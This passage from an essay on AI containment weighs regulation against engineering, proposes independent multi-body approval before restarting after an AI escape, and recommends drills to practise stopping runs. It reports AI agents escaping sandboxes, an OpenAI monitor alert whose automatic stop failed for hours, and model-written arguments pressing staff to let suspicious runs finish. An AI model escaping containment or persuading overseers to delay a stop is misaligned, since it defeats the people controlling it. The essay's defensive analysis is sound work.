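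There are better reasons to be wary of heavy regulation. AI changes so fast that detailed rules may soon require the wrong precautions, and a company that has met them may stop looking for other dangers. Compliance can take skilled people away from repairing the containment system. A regulator is also one more institution that companies can lobby and whose officials can panic. If every laboratory follows the same official checklist, an omission from it leaves them all with the same weakness. The Fable 5 directive cut off honest users, including people who would have used the model to find flaws in their own software, before anyone had settled how serious the jailbreak was.

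Goertzel adds that restricting one company's model does little when an attacker can get a similar ability from a freely available one. He is promoting his own design for safer AI, but he sensibly limits the claim to software, where people can repair most of the damage and the same skill helps defenders. He doesn't apply it to engineered pathogens, because nobody can recall one after its release. An AI escape from which the keepers could not recover would be more like the release of a pathogen, so his argument is weaker for the escapes that containment most needs to prevent.

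Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, considers containment a problem that engineers can solve by finding each fault, fixing it and improving their process. He told the journalist Ezra Klein that 80% of Nvidia works on verification and 10% to 20% on design, and that AI laboratories have roughly the opposite balance. Zinner reports that Huang would not be surprised if proper testing raised the computing power needed to develop a model tenfold. Huang has a financial interest in this, since Nvidia would sell much of that computing power. But if AI laboratories adopted Nvidia's balance, they would change more than most regulators have asked them to. Huang also welcomes outside auditors and thinks that companies should not release a system they can't control. He and the supporters of licensing disagree mainly about who should decide whether a company has control.

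A compromise would be to regulate who decides and leave the technical details to the engineers. The law could require an independent body to approve a restart after a serious escape without telling the company how to build its sandbox. Goertzel suggests a rule for checking a model's output that would also suit restarts, in which any one checker can block but none can approve alone. Suppose three bodies must all agree before training restarts, and each would wrongly approve 10% of unsafe restarts. If their mistakes were independent, all three would approve one unsafe restart in 1,000. But if each also wrongly blocked 10% of safe restarts, at least one would block 27% of them. Companies will say that is too many for ordinary work, and they may be right, but the rule is easier to justify after an agent has already escaped.

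### Practising the stop

Investigations and audits mostly examine what has already gone wrong, but the people containing an AI can get experience earlier by practising. Anthropic's flawed sandboxes and OpenAI's escape exercises in September let people watch a container fail while a second barrier still held. Both mainly tested the technical parts of containment, but staff need practice too, and their rules need testing.

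On 20 September OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically, but it continued. Staff were unsure whether it was supposed to have stopped, and somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The 30-minute rule would have ended it roughly two hours sooner. OpenAI could have found this fault without any escape, by planting a false alert in a harmless run and timing how long the run took to stop. If an automatic stop fails one time in five, ten such drills have an 89% chance of revealing the fault. The company would have to interrupt ten runs, but it could choose its least expensive ones.

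Laboratories could practise resisting pressure in the same way. During a drill, a senior manager might ask the team on call to let a suspicious run finish, giving a good commercial reason. In another drill, the request might come with a persuasive technical explanation written by a model. An outside evaluator would record how often the team gave in, and to which arguments. If the team refused thirty times in a row, the 95% upper bound on its rate of giving in to such requests would be about 10%. That is a weak guarantee, but no AI company has published even that much about its own staff.

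These drills have the same weakness as tests of models, because people who recognise a drill will behave better than usual. A team on call may find it easy to refuse a manager who is obviously playing a part, and much harder to refuse one who can affect their careers. Drills work better when they are unannounced and the request comes from the person who would really make it. Senior managers would have to agree beforehand that nobody will suffer for refusing them, and keep to that when the request is real.
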